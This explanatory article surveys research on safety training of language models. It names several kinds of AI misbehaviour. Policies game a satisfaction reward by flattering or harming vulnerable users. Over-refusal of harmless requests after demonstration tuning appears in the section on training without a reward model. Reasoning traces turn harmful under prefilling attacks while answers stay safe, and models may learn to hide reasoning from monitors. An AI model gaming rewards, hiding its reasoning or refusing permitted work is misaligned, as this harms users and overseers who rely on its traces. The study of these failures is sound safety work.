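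In on-policy training, the policy learns only from answers it writes itself. If it almost never writes harmful ones, training has few to reinforce, so the policy should stay fairly safe even when the reward is flawed. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) call this a safety buffer in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. The buffer is probably the best reason to worry less about how training changes a policy.

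The experiment tested the idea on 11 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each trained with GRPO for 300 steps with five answers per prompt. The reward was user satisfaction, as predicted by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Half of the simulated users wanted something that would hurt them later, such as an excuse to drink. The other half responded well to sound advice.

The study used three environments. In Therapy Talk, the policy plays a life coach, and its prompt describes the vulnerable users as insecure and easily persuaded. In Action Advice, it is a general chatbot and must infer from a user's writing style that the user wants approval. In the third, users ask about politics, and the fault is echoing their views. In one published example from Action Advice, an aspiring fashion model asks about taking up smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot replies, "Go for it!" When a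 tired new parent asks about smoking, it suggests seeing a healthcare provider.

GPT-4.1 mini rated how harmful each answer was. The table shows how the gap in harm between the two groups of users correlated with model size and with scores on two safety benchmarks, measured before training. A useful benchmark would have a strong negative correlation with the gap, because higher scores mean a safer model.

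| Environment | Model size | Jailbreak benchmark | Sycophancy benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | −0.84 | −0.09 | +0.31 |
| Action Advice | +0.81 | +0.07 | −0.87 |
| Political questions | +0.72 | +0.21 | −0.57 |

Larger models exploited vulnerable users less than smaller models did in Therapy Talk, but more in the other two environments. In Therapy Talk, they found safe ways to earn a high reward, such as improving their tone. Eshuijs and colleagues changed one feature of the environments at a time and traced this difference to details such as the chatbot's assigned role and whether the user's vulnerability was explicit or implied.

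The buffer therefore exists but doesn't always work. The study rewarded satisfaction, so it doesn't show that a careful safety reward would have the same effect, and its models are small and fairly old. The benchmark results are more worrying, because resistance to jailbreaks before training predicted almost nothing about how a model would behave afterward. This means a developer can't test the starting policy and assume that the result still applies after training.

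### Cheaper ways to refit the reward

Cost is a weaker objection now that language-model judges can replace much of the human comparison work. Even the labelling bills estimated earlier would be a small part of what a large company spends on a frontier model.

But lower costs don't make the refitted reward reliable. Someone still has to check the new judge against human labels on the policy's latest answers, and a stronger judge may miss the same things the old one missed, as the audit of the Jev runs suggested.

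Refitting also has no natural end, because each new reward is used to train a new policy, and the reward has not been fitted to that policy's newest answers. A sensible developer stops at some point and has people test the final policy. The argument claims only that the evidence of safety then comes from this test rather than from the training.

### Harmful reasoning behind a safe answer

Reasoning models raise another problem, because they write a long reasoning trace before the answer, and many rewards score only the answer. A model could work out a bomb design in its trace, refuse to give it in the answer, and still receive the full reward.

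Whether this matters depends partly on who can read the reasoning trace. Latif and colleagues point out that open models show users the trace, so harmful instructions in it reach them even if the final answer is harmless. They therefore define one unsafe rate for the final answer and another for the trace and answer together. More reasoning may also make the final answer less safe. Qwen3 models allow a clean comparison because users can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights.

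| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase was statistically significant only at the three smaller sizes, so larger models may not have the problem.

Zhou and colleagues measured the mismatch rate, the share of responses in which either the trace or the answer is safe, but not both. They count a trace as safe if at least one sentence recognises the harm and turns away from it, or if a guard classifier finds nothing harmful in the whole trace. Across five models, the mismatch rate ranged from 0% to 26.2% on StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests.

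Adding a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reasoning, raised the mismatch rate in nine of ten comparisons across two test sets. For Gemma4-8B on StrongReject, the rate rose from 5.8% to 37.4%, while 97.4% of the answers remained safe. Only 2.6% of the answers were harmful, so at least 34.8% of responses must have paired harmful reasoning with a safe answer. A reward based only on the final answer would therefore penalize almost none of the responses.

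The paper calls this "deceptive safety alignment", but the measure detects inconsistency, not an intention to deceive. After a prefilling attack, a safe answer can also mean that the model recovered from reasoning that the attacker started.

For a harmful prompt, SARA gives half of its reward to the trace and half to the answer:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{trace}}\Big(1-\frac{k}{N}\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{answer}}.$$

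Here $R_{\text{trace}}$ and $R_{\text{answer}}$ are safety scores from 0 to 1, $N$ is the number of sentences in the trace, and $k$ is the number before the first sentence that identifies the harm. Suppose a 20-sentence trace scores 0.9 and first identifies the harm in its fifth sentence, so $k = 4$. If the answer is fully safe, the reward is 0.86. If the trace never identifies the harm, $k$ equals $N$ and the reward for the same answer is only 0.5. For harmless prompts, a separate judge penalises refusals.

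Training used 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, half of them with misleading reasoning already filled in. The next table compares versions of the reward on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The first two columns of results cover StrongReject with prefilling, and the last two cover 500 ordinary requests from the SafeChain set.

| What the reward scores | Safe answers, prefilled | Trace matches answer, prefilled | Safe answers, ordinary | Trace matches answer, ordinary |
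|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.9 | 66.8 | 79.8 | 85.0 |
| Final answer | 99.4 | 70.9 | 98.8 | 96.3 |
| Safety of the whole trace | 99.4 | 84.4 | 97.4 | 96.0 |
| Early recognition of harm | 93.3 | 81.5 | 87.4 | 91.8 |
| All three (SARA) | 97.4 | 85.3 | 95.4 | 96.4 |

On ordinary requests, the answer-only reward made the trace consistent with the answer about as well as SARA did. SARA did better on consistency under attack, but its answers were somewhat less safe in both settings. With prefilling, about 8 of 313 answers were unsafe with SARA, compared with 2 with the answer-only reward. On ordinary requests, 23 of 500 were unsafe with SARA, compared with 6. Rewarding the safety of the whole trace reduced answer safety much less and came within a point of SARA on consistency, so it may be the better choice for many developers.

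The figures may also overstate the gains in reasoning, because the same judge was used to detect safety-aware sentences in both training and evaluation. It agreed with people 95% of the time, but a policy trained against it could have learned to write the kind of sentences it detects. Latif and colleagues' method, which bases three quarters of the reward on the answer and one quarter on the trace, has a similar problem because Claude Opus 4.8 judged the responses both during training and afterwards.

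Another drawback of rewarding the trace is that the policy may learn to hide harmful reasoning if the reward penalises it. A developer who reads traces to catch bad behaviour would then lose that warning. Because of this risk, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see the reasoning at all, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. SARA does let its grader see the reasoning, but its experiments don't show whether this is safe, because they never test whether the trained model's traces still reveal what it is going to do.

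Hiding the reasoning trace from graders may not keep it useful as a warning either. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers (2026) found that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write. They expect reading traces to become less useful as models improve, although they call both of their measures imperfect.

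### Training without a reward model

A developer can avoid the reward model's errors by fine-tuning the policy on examples of good answers. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test of this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-team data and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe answers, most of which were refusals. They checked the answers by hand, mixed between 100 and 2,000 of the examples with 20,000 ordinary instructions, and fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on each mixture.

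A few hundred demonstrations made the models substantially safer and barely changed their scores on standard benchmarks. But adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, such as "How can I kill weeds?" Policies trained on an unbalanced reward also do this, so over-refusal isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

The team also relied on a reward model to measure the result, and they trained it only on red-team conversations. They admit that it often scored helpful answers as harmful, so over-refusal can show up in its scores as an improvement in safety.

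Reinforcement learning has done better in more recent comparisons, at least for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues trained two models on the same 2,000 prompts, once with SafePath, a supervised method, and once with the answer-only reward. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of safe answers to ordinary harmful requests rose from 79.8% to 80.4% with SafePath and to 98.8% with the reward. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it rose from 64.0% to 84.2% with SafePath and to 96.6% with the reward. SafePath also lowered the larger model's helpfulness score on harmless requests that sound dangerous from 97.8 to 66.1, while the reward raised it to 99.6. SafePath raised the smaller model's score, so training on demonstrations doesn't always cause over-refusal.

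One likely reason for the difference is that demonstrations contain someone else's reasoning. The policy learns to continue from text it wouldn't have written, and a small departure early in its own reasoning can lead to text the demonstrations didn't cover. Training on other models' text also bypasses the safety buffer that Eshuijs and colleagues describe.

DPO on fixed pairs has no separate reward model that a policy could exploit, but it learns whatever the pairs favour. It made both OLMo versions less safe, and the Tulu 3 models also became less safe during DPO. If the chosen answer in a pair is harmful, DPO will make such answers more likely, just as a reward model trained on that pair would learn to score them highly.

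All of these methods still need reliable labels. For demonstrations, someone has to decide whether an answer is safe enough to imitate, and for DPO, which of two answers is better. A language model can make many of these decisions, but a developer then needs people's judgements to check the language model. Demonstrations need far fewer labels than a reward model does, but they cover fewer situations, and a developer still has to judge the trained model's answers to find out whether the model is safe.

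### What OpenAI now requires besides the reward

A safety case is a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given setting (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

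Some of the guidelines are meant to improve the reward. Under these, agents and people should review the training data, and developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks. Other guidelines are based on the assumption that training will sometimes fail anyway. Among these, The Indian Express lists isolated environments, live monitoring and tamper-proof records of what agents did. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model.

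The rules also govern who can stop a training run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu 卜), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes a "dissent report" in which a colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and the training team has to reply. Any senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

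Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment. By November, the company was using safety cases, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accepted the argument's conclusion: "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". During training, OpenAI therefore relies heavily on monitoring and on cutting the model off from the live internet. It gives alignment more weight as models gain wider access, and requires a safety review before each stage.

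Testing the finished model can miss failures too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it safer in real use.

A safety case has an obvious weakness when the company that writes it wants to continue the training run. OpenAI has since brought in four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One claim Apollo will examine is that training did not give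 models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. To test it, Apollo will get training data, intermediate checkpoints and records of changes made during training. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.
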